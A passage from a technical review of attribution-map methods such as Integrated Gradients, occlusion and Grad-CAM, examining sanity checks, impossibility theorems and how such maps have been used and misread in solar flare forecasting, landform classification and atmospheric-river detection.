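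Correlated inputs cause a related difficulty. If two neighbouring pixels almost always have the same value, one network can rely on the left pixel and another on the right, with equal accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful to each such network, stay the same from one network to the next, and order every pair of inputs. Averaging over many networks gives the two pixels equal credit but no longer ranks one above the other. The climate benchmark used strongly correlated temperatures, which may be why a network that predicted the output almost perfectly still divided it among the cells somewhat differently from F.

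Benchmark designers try to leave the network few useful cues other than the object itself. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes' colour, size, angle and position are random, and the test images use different backgrounds from the training images. Little besides the shape then helps the network classify an image, but we still have to assume that it uses the whole shape.

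### Scrambling the weights

Randomisation tests check whether a map depends on what the network has learned, which is a much weaker requirement than being correct. If randomising the learned weights leaves the map unchanged, the map cannot have depended on them. Guided backpropagation failed this test when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a photograph classifier from the top layer down, and again when they randomised one layer at a time. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed.

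Their other test trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. Their network was large enough to memorise these labels, reaching more than 95 percent accuracy on the training images, but it could not learn any real connection between image and label. For a handwritten 0, guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the digit.

On photographs, as on handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients passed the weight test only when the comparison kept the signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a rank correlation near zero after randomising only the last layer. But a reader could easily miss the difference by eye. In one of Adebayo and colleagues' examples, the shape of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, because multiplying by (xᵢ − bᵢ) reproduces the shape whatever the weights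 are.

The map from an untrained network can also outline objects without that factor. For example, a row of pixels might have the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, and a filter the arbitrary weights 2 and −1. Each response is twice a pixel minus its right-hand neighbour, so the responses are 1, 1, 1, −3, 5, 5, 5. A ReLU sets the −3 to zero, and the score is the sum of the rest. Away from the ends of the row, the gradient is 1 at every pixel except the two beside the edge, where it is −1 and 2, so the map marks the edge even though the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues show the same effect for a single layer of 3 by 3 filters, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active.

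They did not test occlusion. Its values are differences between the network's outputs, so they cannot be insensitive to the weights in the way guided backpropagation is. But covering a bright patch with black changes the input more than covering a dark one, so the absolute values of an occlusion map could resemble the image even in a random network.

### Objections to the randomization test

The outcome depends on the task as well as the method. In photographs with one central object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight the object, since there is little else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to label just one of them. The maps, including those from plain gradients and guided backpropagation, highlighted the object that determined the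 label and differed from those of a random network.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. A common measure of how much a map has changed is the structural similarity index, which contains the factor

(2 × covariance of the two maps + c) / (variance of map 1 + variance of map 2 + c)

where c is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the test reports a large change. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would get one of the best scores. Speckled gradient maps benefit from the same effect.

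A faithful map should also keep some of its structure, because randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers do not respond to a stretch of grass, the layers above cannot make the grass affect the output. Strong responses also tend to stay important. Suppose one group of units has responses ten times as large as those of a second group of the same size, and a unit in the next layer gets random weights. A formula that Binder and colleagues prove gives the weak group only about a 3 percent chance of contributing more in total than the strong group when the strong group's total is positive. In networks with skip connections, randomising a single layer may hardly change the output. The class scores of a ResNet-34 before and after such a change were strongly correlated, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

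In their removal test, Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each photograph, 8 or 15 pixels wide, with pieces of a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and gradient times input. The two tests measure different properties. Guided backpropagation tends to outline objects, and blurring the main object's outlines damages most predictions, but this does not make the map specific to what the network has learned. Kavak and Wachinger found that guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for different classes, which also suggests that its maps lack this specificity.

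Binder and colleagues recommend the randomization test only as a pass-or-fail check. Used this way, it still rules out guided backpropagation for finding a particular network's errors on ordinary photographs, but it does not help choose between Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

### What an attribution cannot reveal about small changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that applies to Integrated Gradients however accurately it is computed. Their theorem covers Shapley values and every other method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity. This form of linearity means that if the score is a sum of separate functions of single pixels, each pixel's attribution depends only on that pixel's function.

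The theorem is about how the score changes when one pixel moves within a small range around its current value. It assumes that the baseline value of that pixel is outside this range. It also assumes that the network could be any member of a family that can combine a given behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size form such a family.

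Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the attribution can reliably distinguish two behaviours inside the range. If sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of detecting one behaviour and specificity the guaranteed rate of recognising the other, then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing. Four functions of a single pixel show why. The pixel has the value 1 and the baseline is 0, so completeness forces the attribution to equal S(1) − S(0):

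| Score as the pixel rises from 0 | Attribution at 1 | Change in score if the pixel rises to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily with slope 1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| Rises to 1 at 0.5, then stays flat | 1 | 0 |
| Rises to 1.5 at 0.5, then falls with slope 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Falls to −0.5 at 0.5, then rises with slope 1 | 0 | +0.1 |

The first three functions have the same attribution but respond to a small increase in three different ways. The fourth has zero attribution, although its score is sensitive to the pixel. A positive value on an Integrated Gradients map of a magnetogram therefore does not mean that a slightly stronger field at that pixel would raise the predicted chance of a flare.

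Switching to another method with the same properties does not help. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions anyway. Occlusion-1 is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it, but with a fill value of 0 it gives the same four numbers as Integrated Gradients. The plain gradient gets all four cases right because the question is about a small change, but it would fail for a larger one.

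The theorem covers the worst case, and attribution might work better on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on each of three sets of small images. For 20 images per set and ten pixels per image, they changed the value of one pixel at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. They then checked whether the attribution predicted the direction of the change in the score, and whether it predicted that the score was unusually sensitive to the pixel. Integrated Gradients was close to guessing on both, as were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and the other methods they tried. The experiment therefore shows how hard it is to predict the effect of single pixels in image networks, rather than a weakness specific to Integrated Gradients.

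The theorem rules out only using attributions to predict the effects of small changes to the input. For such predictions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the network again. Suppose the score can change by at most 1 for each unit of change in a pixel, and we want to detect a change of 0.01 in the score when the pixel moves by up to 0.05. By their formula, n random trials succeed with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which is 92 percent for five trials. Testing ten pixels jointly requires about 20,000 runs to achieve a success rate above 90 percent, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

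Patch occlusion is a query of this kind, but it tries only one replacement value for each patch.

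## Solar flare forecasting

A solar flare is a sudden burst of radiation from the Sun. Most flares come from active regions, areas of strong magnetic field that often contain sunspots. Scientists use satellite measurements to class flares by their peak X-ray brightness, with each class ten times as strong as the one below. The top two classes, M and X, can disrupt radio, satellites and power grids. Most networks that forecast flares take line-of-sight magnetograms as input, which record only the part of the magnetic field that points towards or away from the observer. Researchers often rate the forecasts by the true skill score, the share of flaring cases that a network predicts minus the share of quiet cases that it wrongly flags. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. A network that predicts 80 of 100 flaring cases and wrongly flags 30 of 100 quiet ones scores 0.8 − 0.3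 = 0.5.

Solar physicists already knew that flares are common along the polarity inversion line, where strong magnetic fields of opposite sign meet. A map that highlights this line therefore looks convincing whether or not the network uses it.

### Occlusion maps and the area between the poles

Bhattacharjee, Alshehhi and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised convolutional neural networks for classification of flaring and nonflaring active regions*, made the occlusion maps that Sun and colleagues later criticised. Their network classifies active regions by whether they produce at least one M- or X-class flare while crossing the visible disk. They trained and validated it on 161 flaring regions and 696 others, resizing every magnetogram to 256 by 256 pixels, whatever its original size and shape. The true skill score was 0.51 in cross-validation and 0.52 on later regions.

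To make an occlusion map, Bhattacharjee and colleagues set a square of 100 by 100 pixels to zero and moved it across the image one pixel at a time. They gave each pixel the average change over all the squares that had covered it, then divided the map by its maximum and coloured everything above 0.9 red. In every example, the red area lay between the positive and negative poles, however far apart these were. The researchers noted that this agrees with the known importance of the polarity inversion line.

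The paper describes the recorded change in two ways. The main text defines it as the change in the predicted label, which is 1 if the network's output is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A figure caption describes it as the change in the output itself, and the appendix uses the same symbol for both. If the map records outputs, a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 counts as 0.40 and a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 counts as 0.04. If it records labels, the first fall counts as 0 and the second as 1, and each map value is the share of squares covering that pixel that reverse the decision.

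On either reading, a network that ignores the inversion line could produce the same red area. Suppose each pole is a single point, the two are 60 pixels apart in the same row, and the network adds their contributions. By the two-source arithmetic for patch occlusion, the averaged map is at its maximum from one pole to the other and stays above 0.9 of that maximum for 7 pixels beyond each pole. This margin is 10 pixels if the network needs both poles and 4 if either is enough. If the map records labels, the additive case becomes the one that needs both poles when covering one pole brings the output below 0.5, and the one where either is enough when it doesn't.

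The shape of the red area could help distinguish these explanations. In all three cases it extends only 10 pixels above and below the row, forming a band along the line joining the poles. An inversion line usually runs across that line, so a network that relied on the inversion line would produce a red area elongated in the same direction as the inversion line. Real poles are broad and irregular, which would make the difference less clear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not measure the shapes.

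A red area halfway between the poles would be stronger evidence that the network uses something in the gap if the poles were more than 110 pixels apart. At that distance, the map of a network that adds the poles or needs both falls below 0.9 of its maximum at the midpoint. The study doesn't report separations in resized pixels, so we cannot tell whether any of its examples meet this condition.

On a typical frame, the mask covered about 9 by 5 degrees of the solar surface, or roughly 110,000 by 60,000 kilometres. In tests with artificial magnetograms, the network responded most strongly to pairs of poles that were each about 25,000 kilometres across, so a single mask could hide both poles.

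### Total flux and the size of the frame

Other evidence in the same study suggests the network mainly measured how much magnetic field a region contained. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared it with a simpler classifier that used only each region's area and total unsigned flux, which adds up the strength of the field regardless of its sign. The two models found flaring regions about equally often, from three days before a flare to three days after it. When the researchers sorted the magnetograms into ten groups by the network's output, the average flux rose with the output for both flaring and non-flaring regions.

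Total unsigned flux is a sum over pixels, so a network that measured only this would match the additive case above. Its occlusion map would be brightest between two nearby poles even though the inversion line did not affect the score. The occlusion maps therefore do not show that the network used the inversion line. The correlation with flux does not prove that the network ignored it either, since large regions often have strong inversion lines too.

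Bhattacharjee and colleagues then tested the network with artificial bipoles, pairs of circles with uniform fields of opposite sign. At a field strength of 2,000 gauss, the output peaked at about 0.5 for circles with a radius of 3,500 kilometres and at about 0.8 for a radius of 12,500 kilometres. These peaks moved when they changed the dimensions of the frame around the bipole. The network could therefore give a different output for the same magnetic structure just because the frame was larger.

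Resizing explains how the network could learn this. A large active region comes in a large frame, which has to shrink more to fit into 256 by 256 pixels. Coarse detail therefore indicates a large region, and large regions flare more often. Neither an occlusion map nor an Integrated Gradients map can reveal this dependence, because no single part of the image contains the size of the frame. The researchers exposed the problem only by using artificial images in which they could vary one property at a time.

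The network also gave higher outputs to bipoles with the negative pole on the left than to their mirror images. The training data had 25 percent more samples from the Sun's southern hemisphere than from the northern, and the usual order of the poles differs between the hemispheres. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues reversed the polarity of all the training images and trained again, the preference reversed too. Networks trained on different parts of the data also gave outputs that varied by about 0.4 for the same bipole, so a map made for one network may not hold for another.

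Bhattacharjee and colleagues considered the shape of the highlighted regions in their maps worth studying, but only after artificial influences on the output had been removed. The same caution applies to later studies that resize active regions to a fixed square, including that of Sun and colleagues.

### Integrated Gradients from the first frame

Sun and colleagues gave their network the easier task of distinguishing regions that would produce an M- or X-class flare in the next 24 hours from regions with no flare of any size in the 24 hours before or after the forecast. They left out regions that then produced only weaker flares. They reduced each magnetogram to 128 by 128 pixels, which changed its proportions. On data from the newer of two satellites, the convolutional network reached a true skill score of 0.84. A recurrent network reached 0.88 using only four summary numbers tracked over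 24 hours, including the region's area and total unsigned flux.

The maps cover four active regions that changed from quiet to about to flare. The data were split so that the network used for each region's map was not trained on that region. Each map explains the last magnetogram in the region's sequence, using the first as the baseline. By completeness, the attributions add up to the rise in the network's score between the two frames.

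Sun and colleagues considered an all-zero baseline naive for magnetic data, whose values can be positive or negative and cover a wide range. They also wanted to know which changes in the field had raised the prediction. The first frame is a suitable baseline for that purpose, especially in these four regions, where the predicted probability rose during the sequence.

In all four maps, magnetic flux was generally emerging where attributions were positive and cancelling where they were negative, and the positive attributions outweighed the negative ones. Sun and colleagues concluded that emerging flux had raised the predicted probability and cancelling flux had lowered it.

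This account is more specific than "the network looks between the poles", but a network could fit it without recognising emergence as a process. Suppose the network's score rises by 0.001 for every gauss of field strength, whatever the sign. At a pixel where the field strengthens from −200 to −500 gauss, the change from the baseline is −300 and the gradient is −0.001, so the attribution is +0.3. If the field weakens from −500 to −200 gauss, the attribution is −0.3. A network that measured only total unsigned flux would therefore give positive attributions to emerging flux and negative ones to cancelling flux. The maps in both studies are compatible with such a network.

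A sunspot that drifts a few pixels without changing weakens the field behind it and strengthens the field ahead. With the first frame as the baseline, this can also produce a negative attribution beside a positive one, as if flux had cancelled in one place and emerged in another. The straight path also passes through images that the Sun never produced, such as one with a half-strength copy of the spot at each position. Sun and colleagues suggested instead following the actual sequence of magnetograms from the first frame to the last.

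Sun and colleagues also tried their methods on artificial bipoles that the network classified as about to flare. Integrated Gradients mainly highlighted the centres of the two poles and assigned more attribution to the negative one. The uneven hemispheres that caused a similar preference in the earlier study might explain this, but they did not test that explanation. Grad-CAM seemed to leave out the poles and highlighted the background and sometimes the inversion line.

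### A false polarity inversion line

The most useful result came from HARP 5982, an active region near the edge of the solar disk. The largest positive area on its map lay over a newly formed inversion line in the outer part of a sunspot, but that line was an effect of perspective.

A line-of-sight magnetogram records the field strength multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the field and the line of sight. At a point 60 degrees from the centre of the disk, a vertical field is at 60 degrees to the line of sight. A sunspot's field fans out, so on the side towards the edge of the disk it might lean another 40 degrees away from the observer, making the angle 100 degrees. A field of 1,000 gauss then appears as 1,000 × cos 100° = −174 gauss. On the other side, where it leans 40 degrees towards the observer, it appears as 1,000 × cos 20° = +940 gauss. The magnetogram shows two polarities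 with a boundary between them, although the field points out of the Sun on both sides.

According to the map, this boundary pushed the network towards predicting a flare. Sun and colleagues concluded that the network could not recognise the artefact by itself and suggested adding the region's position on the disk as an input.

Another region, HARP 5107, had a similar false line that hardly changed during the sequence, and this line received much less attribution on the map. The network may have relied on it just as much, because the first-frame baseline also contained the line and the map therefore left out any contribution it made to the initial score. Checking this would require a baseline without the line.

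### Testing the claim about resolution and interpretability

Sun and colleagues did not run occlusion on their own network. They decided against it because of the computation involved and because the result depends on the size and shape of the patch. When they called their maps better in resolution and interpretability, they were comparing them with the published maps of other networks. The two studies differed in almost everything that can affect a map:

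| | Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Will the region produce an M- or X-class flare at any time while it crosses the disk? | Will it produce one within 24 hours, or stay free of all flares? |
| Input size | 256 by 256 | 128 by 128 |
| True skill score | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| What represents absence | Zero field inside the patch | The first frame of the sequence |
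| What the map explains | The output or label for one magnetogram | The change in score since the first frame |
| What the figures show | Areas above 0.9 of the maximum | Contours around large smoothed attributions |

The claim about resolution is correct for the published pictures. The occlusion patch was 39 percent as wide as its image. Smoothing in the Integrated Gradients maps merges equal peaks less than 6 pixels apart, or about 5 percent of the width of a 128-pixel image, so their contours could show structure about eight times as fine as the occlusion maps could. The limit is finer still if the maps were smoothed after being enlarged to the original size.

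Sun and colleagues argued that Integrated Gradients gives high-resolution maps because it divides the change in score among individual pixels. This division establishes the grid resolution but not the effective resolution, which the study did not test.

Occlusion does not require a patch of 100 pixels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose that size because it changed the output enough to measure. A patch 8 pixels wide on a 128-pixel image would cover 6 percent of the width, close to the limit set by the smoothing. A patch that small might miss duplicated evidence, but the published comparison does not show whether it would.

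The claim about interpretability is based on visual inspection of four active regions. The contours enclose only the largest attributions, so they do not show how much the rest of the image contributed to the score. Sun and colleagues did not report whether removing the highlighted pixels lowered the score, or whether randomising the network's weights changed the maps. Without such tests, the agreement between the maps and solar physics is evidence only that the maps are plausible.

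The false inversion line is stronger evidence, because an expert hoping to see real precursors of flares would not have wanted the network to use it. Others can also test whether the network relied on the line by replacing it with the same pixels from the first frame and running the network again. If the predicted flare probability falls, the network did rely on it. The 100-pixel occlusion mask would probably have covered much of the sunspot along with the line, so it could not have separated their effects.

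A fairer comparison would use the same network and the same first frame for both methods. Occlusion would replace each patch with the same area of that frame and measure the change in the score. With 8-pixel patches moved 4 pixels at a time, this takes 31 × 31 = 961 forward passes per magnetogram. Researchers could then compare each change with the sum of the Integrated Gradients attributions inside the patch. Large differences would show where interactions between patches matter, and repeating the test with wider patches would help find duplicated evidence.

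### Maps of the whole solar disk

Sun and colleagues also compared their maps with those in *Visual Explanation of a Deep Learning Solar Flare Forecast Model* (Yi, Moon and colleagues, 2021). The network in that paper uses a magnetogram of the whole visible Sun to predict whether a flare will occur that day, and it reached a true skill score of 0.65. Yi and colleagues applied Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation and found that the polarity inversion line was an important feature. Active regions with high Grad-CAM values also produced more flares than those with low values.

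The evidence that the model focuses on the polarity inversion line is weaker than it seems. As Sun and colleagues point out, Grad-CAM was too coarse to show structure within an active region, and guided backpropagation picked out the line instead. That method behaves much like an edge detector, whatever the network has learned, and an inversion line between strong fields is one of the sharpest edges in a magnetogram. *Machine learning in solar physics*, a 2023 review, nevertheless reports that the model "correctly focuses on the polarity inversion line", basing "correctly" on agreement with what physicists already knew.

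Yi and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM values correlated well with nine physical measurements of active regions, including total flux and total electric current. Several of these are totals, which tend to be higher in larger regions. The correlation shows that the highlighted regions were magnetically substantial, but not which property the network used.

Two studies from 2023 applied Integrated Gradients to the whole solar disk, and both considered its maps noisier than the alternatives. In *Explaining Full-disk Deep Learning Model for Solar Flare Prediction using Attribution Methods*, Pandey, Angryk and Aydin (2023) trained a version of VGG-16 on 63,649 hourly images of 512 by 512 pixels. The model predicted M- and X-class flares within 24 hours with a true skill score of 0.51. Near the edge of the disk, where many forecasting systems do not operate, it correctly predicted 77 percent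 of X-class cases and 52 percent of M-class cases.

They compared Integrated Gradients with Guided Grad-CAM and Deep SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT attributions over several baselines. All three highlighted active regions, but Guided Grad-CAM and Deep SHAP gave finer detail with less noise than Integrated Gradients. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, preferred Integrated Gradients for its detail. Neither judgement shows which map is more faithful, and much of Guided Grad-CAM's sharpness comes from guided backpropagation.

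The baseline may account for some of the noise. Pandey and colleagues used an image of zeros, but they trained on compressed magnetograms with values from 0 (black, strong negative field) to 255 (white, strong positive field), in which zero field is a mid-grey of about 128. Unless the software shifted these values before input, the baseline represented a Sun covered in strong negative field. Every quiet pixel would then differ from the baseline by about 128 and could receive a substantial attribution, while the strongest negative fields would hardly differ from it and would receive almost none. A mid-grey baseline would avoid both problems.

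The second study, *Explainable Deep Learning-based Solar Flare Prediction with post hoc Attention* (Pandey, Angryk and colleagues, 2023), used a version of the AlexNet classifier and reached the same average skill score. For a flare near the eastern edge of the Sun, all three methods highlighted the small active region that produced it about five and a half hours later. Pandey and colleagues took this agreement as support for the reliability of the explanation.

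The three methods are not independent, however. Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which often approximates Integrated Gradients closely, and Guided Grad-CAM responds to edges. In a full-disk magnetogram, the active regions contain almost all the contrast. Methods that partly reproduce the image will therefore agree on the active regions even if none of them describes the network well.

Maps that leave out an active region are more informative, because contrast alone does not explain the omission. In one example from the VGG-16 study, the network gave a flare probability of 0.93, and the maps highlighted two of the three active regions on the disk, including the one that later flared. The flare was a C8.5, just below the M class, so the forecast counted as a false alarm. A simple test of the maps would be to set the field to zero over each active region in turn and check whether the probability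 falls most for the highlighted ones. Both studies rejected methods that alter the input because the altered images may be unlike the training data. But Integrated Gradients also evaluates the network on artificial images along its path, and an image with one active region replaced by quiet Sun might be less unusual than those.

### Distance to active regions as a score

Researchers have also tried to evaluate attribution maps quantitatively rather than by visual impression. Pandey, Ji and colleagues used a questionnaire to have people assess Guided Grad-CAM maps of X-class flares (*Exploring Deep Learning for Full-disk Solar Flare Prediction*). Adeyeha, Pandey and Aydin (2024) automated the assessment for two full-disk networks and 5,923 magnetograms (*Large Scale Evaluation of Deep Learning-based Explainable Solar Flare Forecasting Models*).

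Their program finds edges in the Guided Grad-CAM map, groups them into clusters and draws an outline around each. It extends the outlines by 40 pixels to the west and 5 to the east to allow for the Sun's rotation. The proximity score is the average distance in pixels from each known active region to the nearest outline, where a region inside an outline counts as zero. The colocation ratio is the share of active regions that lie inside an outline.

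| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity score, all images (lower is closer) | 61.4 | 29.4 |
| Colocation ratio, all images | 0.553 | 0.550 |
| Proximity score, correctly predicted flares | 59.4 | 52.0 |
| Proximity score, correctly predicted quiet periods | 61.7 | 28.5 |
| Colocation ratio, correctly predicted flares | 0.574 | 0.463 |

Both networks' maps missed about 45 percent of the active regions, but the second network's maps missed by less. Dividing each proximity score by the share of regions missed gives an average miss of about 137 pixels for the first network and 65 for the second. Adeyeha and colleagues concluded that the second network located flares more accurately and consistently. Most of its advantage came from images it correctly classified as quiet. For correctly predicted flares, its proximity score was only slightly better than the first network's,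 and its colocation ratio was worse.

Both measures assess plausibility, because they compare the map with the positions of active regions rather than with the network's behaviour. They can therefore penalise a faithful map. Suppose the disk has four active regions and a network bases its forecast on only one of them. A map that highlights just that region, with the other three each 200 pixels away, gets a proximity score of 150 and a colocation ratio of 0.25. A useless map that outlines the whole disk gets a perfect proximity score of 0 and a perfect colocation ratio of 1.

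Measuring only the distance to the region that flared would remove the penalty for ignoring the others. It would still not measure faithfulness, since a network can make a correct forecast for the wrong reason. For example, a map that highlighted the false inversion line in HARP 5982 would score well for proximity because the region did go on to flare, and the score would not reveal the fault that Sun and colleagues found.

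### Magnetic measurements inside the highlighted area

Newer work compares maps with physical measurements in more detail. In *Explainable AI for Solar Flare Prediction*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a network on four components of the magnetic field to predict flares of class C or above within 24 hours. They padded each region with zeros before resizing it to 512 by 512 pixels, which preserved its proportions, but the physical size of a pixel still varied between regions. The network's true skill score was 0.75, and 0.73 on active regions not in the training data.

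They used Grad-CAM but kept its negative values, which mark areas that lower the predicted chance of a flare. Their map has 64 by 64 cells, spaced 8 pixels apart. If the network's residual blocks contain the usual pairs of 3 by 3 filters, each cell depends on a patch 74 pixels wide, or 14 percent of the image's width. This is much finer than Bhattacharjee and colleagues' occlusion patch but coarser than the smoothed Integrated Gradients contours.

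Zheng and colleagues then turned the map into a mask by keeping the cells with large absolute values. Inside it they calculated sixteen standard measurements, such as total flux and magnetic energy, and trained three simpler classifiers on them. For comparison, they did the same with a standard mask of the whole active region and with a mask of the area around the inversion line. The table gives the average true skill scores on samples for which all three masks existed:

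| Classifier | Grad-CAM mask | Whole active region | Inversion line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Random forest | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Support vector machine | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The highlighted area thus contained about as much information for forecasting as the whole active region, but this does not establish that the network used that information. Several of the sixteen measurements are totals that depend on the size of the mask, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the poor result for the inversion line to its small area. Testing random masks of the same size as the Grad-CAM mask within the active region would show how much the choice of location added.

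In their second analysis, Zheng and colleagues counted the pixels of each polarity inside the highlighted areas. In flaring regions, areas that raised the prediction had, most often, about twice as many pixels of one polarity as of the other. Areas that lowered it usually had only one polarity. This description is more specific than "complex magnetic field", and one could test it by changing the balance of polarities in an artificial magnetogram while keeping the total flux constant, then checking whether the output changes. Zheng and colleagues did not run such a test or remove the highlighted areas to measure the effect on the network.

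They also preferred Grad-CAM because it produces connected areas, whereas other methods often produce fragmented ones. Sun and colleagues had criticised the same method for failing to show individual magnetic elements. The two groups meant different things by "interpretability". Connected areas are convenient for calculating physical quantities, while fine contours are better for noticing a false line at the edge of a sunspot.

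Other studies from 2026 use similar checks. *The Deep Learning-Based Dual-Branch Multimodal Fusion Model for Solar Flare Prediction* (2026) correlates the network's gradients with two measures of magnetic energy and one of the flux near inversion lines. The correlations are modest (0.44, 0.43 and 0.39), so each measure accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the gradients. Even much stronger correlations would not show which pixels the network's predictions depended on.

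*Deep Learning-Enabled Prediction of Geoeffective CMEs Using SOHO and SDO Observations* (2026) also applies Integrated Gradients, to a network that predicts which coronal mass ejections, eruptions of magnetised gas from the Sun, will disturb the Earth's magnetic field. The study presents attribution maps for extreme ultraviolet images of individual events, including a correct prediction from March 2015 and a missed event from May 2019. Rerunning the network with the highlighted areas removed or restored would show whether those areas had lowered its prediction for the missed event.

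## Weather, climate and landform images

Hsu and Li (2023), in *Explainable GeoAI*, ran occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM on the same network, which recognises landforms in overhead images. None of the flare studies ran both occlusion and Integrated Gradients on one network. Hsu and Li judged the maps by what a person would expect to see, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

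### Three methods on one landform classifier

Hsu and Li used 826 images of eight kinds of landform: craters, rivers, meanders, hills, lakes, volcanoes, iceberg tongues and sand dunes. They fine-tuned a pretrained VGG16 on 70 percent of the images. It correctly classified 99.83 percent of the training images and 88.05 percent of the test images.

For the occlusion maps, they moved a black patch across the image one pixel at a time and recorded the fall in the probability of the class at the centre of the patch. The paper does not give the size of the patch. Integrated Gradients started from a black baseline, so both methods used black to represent missing content. Hsu and Li then set six goals for a good map and counted how often each method met them:

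| Goal | Images | Patch occlusion | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows several objects of the same type | 73 | 30% | 71% | 79% |
| Shows several prominent parts of one object | 214 | 31% | 81% | 89% |
| Matches the shape of the object | 826 | 76% | 44% | 79% |
| Highlights the important region | 826 | 81% | 58% | 87% |
| Stays clear when several areas have high contrast | 207 | 86% | 87% | 53% |
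| Stays clear when object and background have low contrast | 152 | 82% | 78% | 50% |

Occlusion and Integrated Gradients differ most on objects with several prominent parts and on images with several objects of the same type. In an image with several volcanoes, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM highlighted more than one, while occlusion highlighted only one. Hsu and Li explain that one volcano can saturate the output, so covering another does not change it.

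That explanation works only if the volcanoes are unequal. If either were enough on its own, covering one would never lower the probability, and the occlusion map would highlight neither. Suppose the score is A + 0.5B up to a maximum of 1, where A and B are 1 when the first and second volcano are visible. Covering the first lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, and covering the second leaves it at 1. Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 to the first and 1/3 to the second. Both maps are correct, because only covering the first volcano lowers the score, but both volcanoes contribute to it as the image is brightened from black. Counting highlighted objects would still treat the occlusion map as a failure because it highlights only one volcano.

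The two methods differ by 3 percentage points, or about 25 images, on the shape of the object. Hsu and Li say both work at the pixel level. For occlusion, the one-pixel step guarantees only the grid resolution. The patch must also have been fairly small compared with the crater to follow its oval outline. The large difference in resolution between the published flare maps is therefore largely due to the 100-pixel patch.

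Integrated Gradients did worst where contrast was unusual. For an erupting volcano on a coast, occlusion and Grad-CAM highlighted the volcano's mouth, while Integrated Gradients also highlighted the gas plume and the coastline. For a white iceberg tongue on a white glacier, the Integrated Gradients highlights spread over much of the image. Hsu and Li count such maps as unclear, but the network may have used the coastline to classify the volcano image. Occlusion could have missed this because each patch leaves most of the coastline visible. Covering the whole coastline at once would test whether the network used it.

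The figures for highlighting the important region have a similar weakness. Grad-CAM marked the surroundings of some sand dunes instead of the dunes, and Hsu and Li treat this as an error. But they trained the network with class labels only, so it could have learned to recognise dunes by the desert around them.

A repeat of the experiment used 540 images of bays, bends, craters, islands and lakes from a second dataset, GeoNat. The network reached 82.52 percent accuracy on the test images, and the three methods showed much the same strengths and weaknesses as in the first experiment. Both experiments used a VGG network, so their agreement is weak evidence about other architectures.

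No method met all six goals, so Hsu and Li recommend using several and cross-checking the results. This is good advice if a disagreement leads to a further test on the network. Agreement alone is weaker evidence than such a test, because two methods can share a fault, such as a black baseline that hides dark objects.

### Counting atmospheric rivers

Mamalakis and colleagues followed their benchmark of circular and square frames with a task from climate science, detecting atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of air rich in water vapour. They used the ClimateNet dataset, which contains 456 days of simulated weather with atmospheric rivers marked by experts. They cut each day's world map into six segments, which gave 2,370 samples for training and 366 for testing. Each input has 192 by 192 pixels and three channels for the east–west wind, the north–south wind and the total water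 vapour. The network classifies each segment as containing no atmospheric river, one, or at least two. It classified 62 percent of the test samples correctly.

The study shows maps for one correctly classified segment with two rivers. Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and gradient times input produced maps too noisy to support any conclusion. Deep SHAP and the combined version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which had done best on the frames, highlighted wind patterns near the two rivers. A coarser version, which spreads credit evenly in the lowest layers, showed two broad patches close to the places the experts had marked.

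Mamalakis and colleagues attribute the noise to shattered gradients, because this network is almost twice as deep as the one for the frames. That does not explain why Deep SHAP remained legible, since on the frames it was about as noisy as Integrated Gradients. Deep SHAP draws its baselines from the training data, and averaging over many of them may have reduced the noise. Running Integrated Gradients with the same baselines would test this.

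The researchers concluded from the legible maps that the network had based its answer on the winds associated with the rivers. They also made maps for the answer "none", which the network had rejected, and found roughly the same patterns with the opposite sign. These maps add little, because training pushes the scores of competing classes in opposite directions.

The evidence for their conclusion is the match with the experts' markings. They point out that those markings are not a ground truth for the network, which may use information from elsewhere in the image. They did not rerun the network with the highlighted winds removed, and they did not try occlusion.

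### What an accuracy of 62 percent means for a map

An attribution map can faithfully describe an inaccurate network. Comparing the map with the physics therefore can't show whether the map is faithful, because the network may not have learned the physics.

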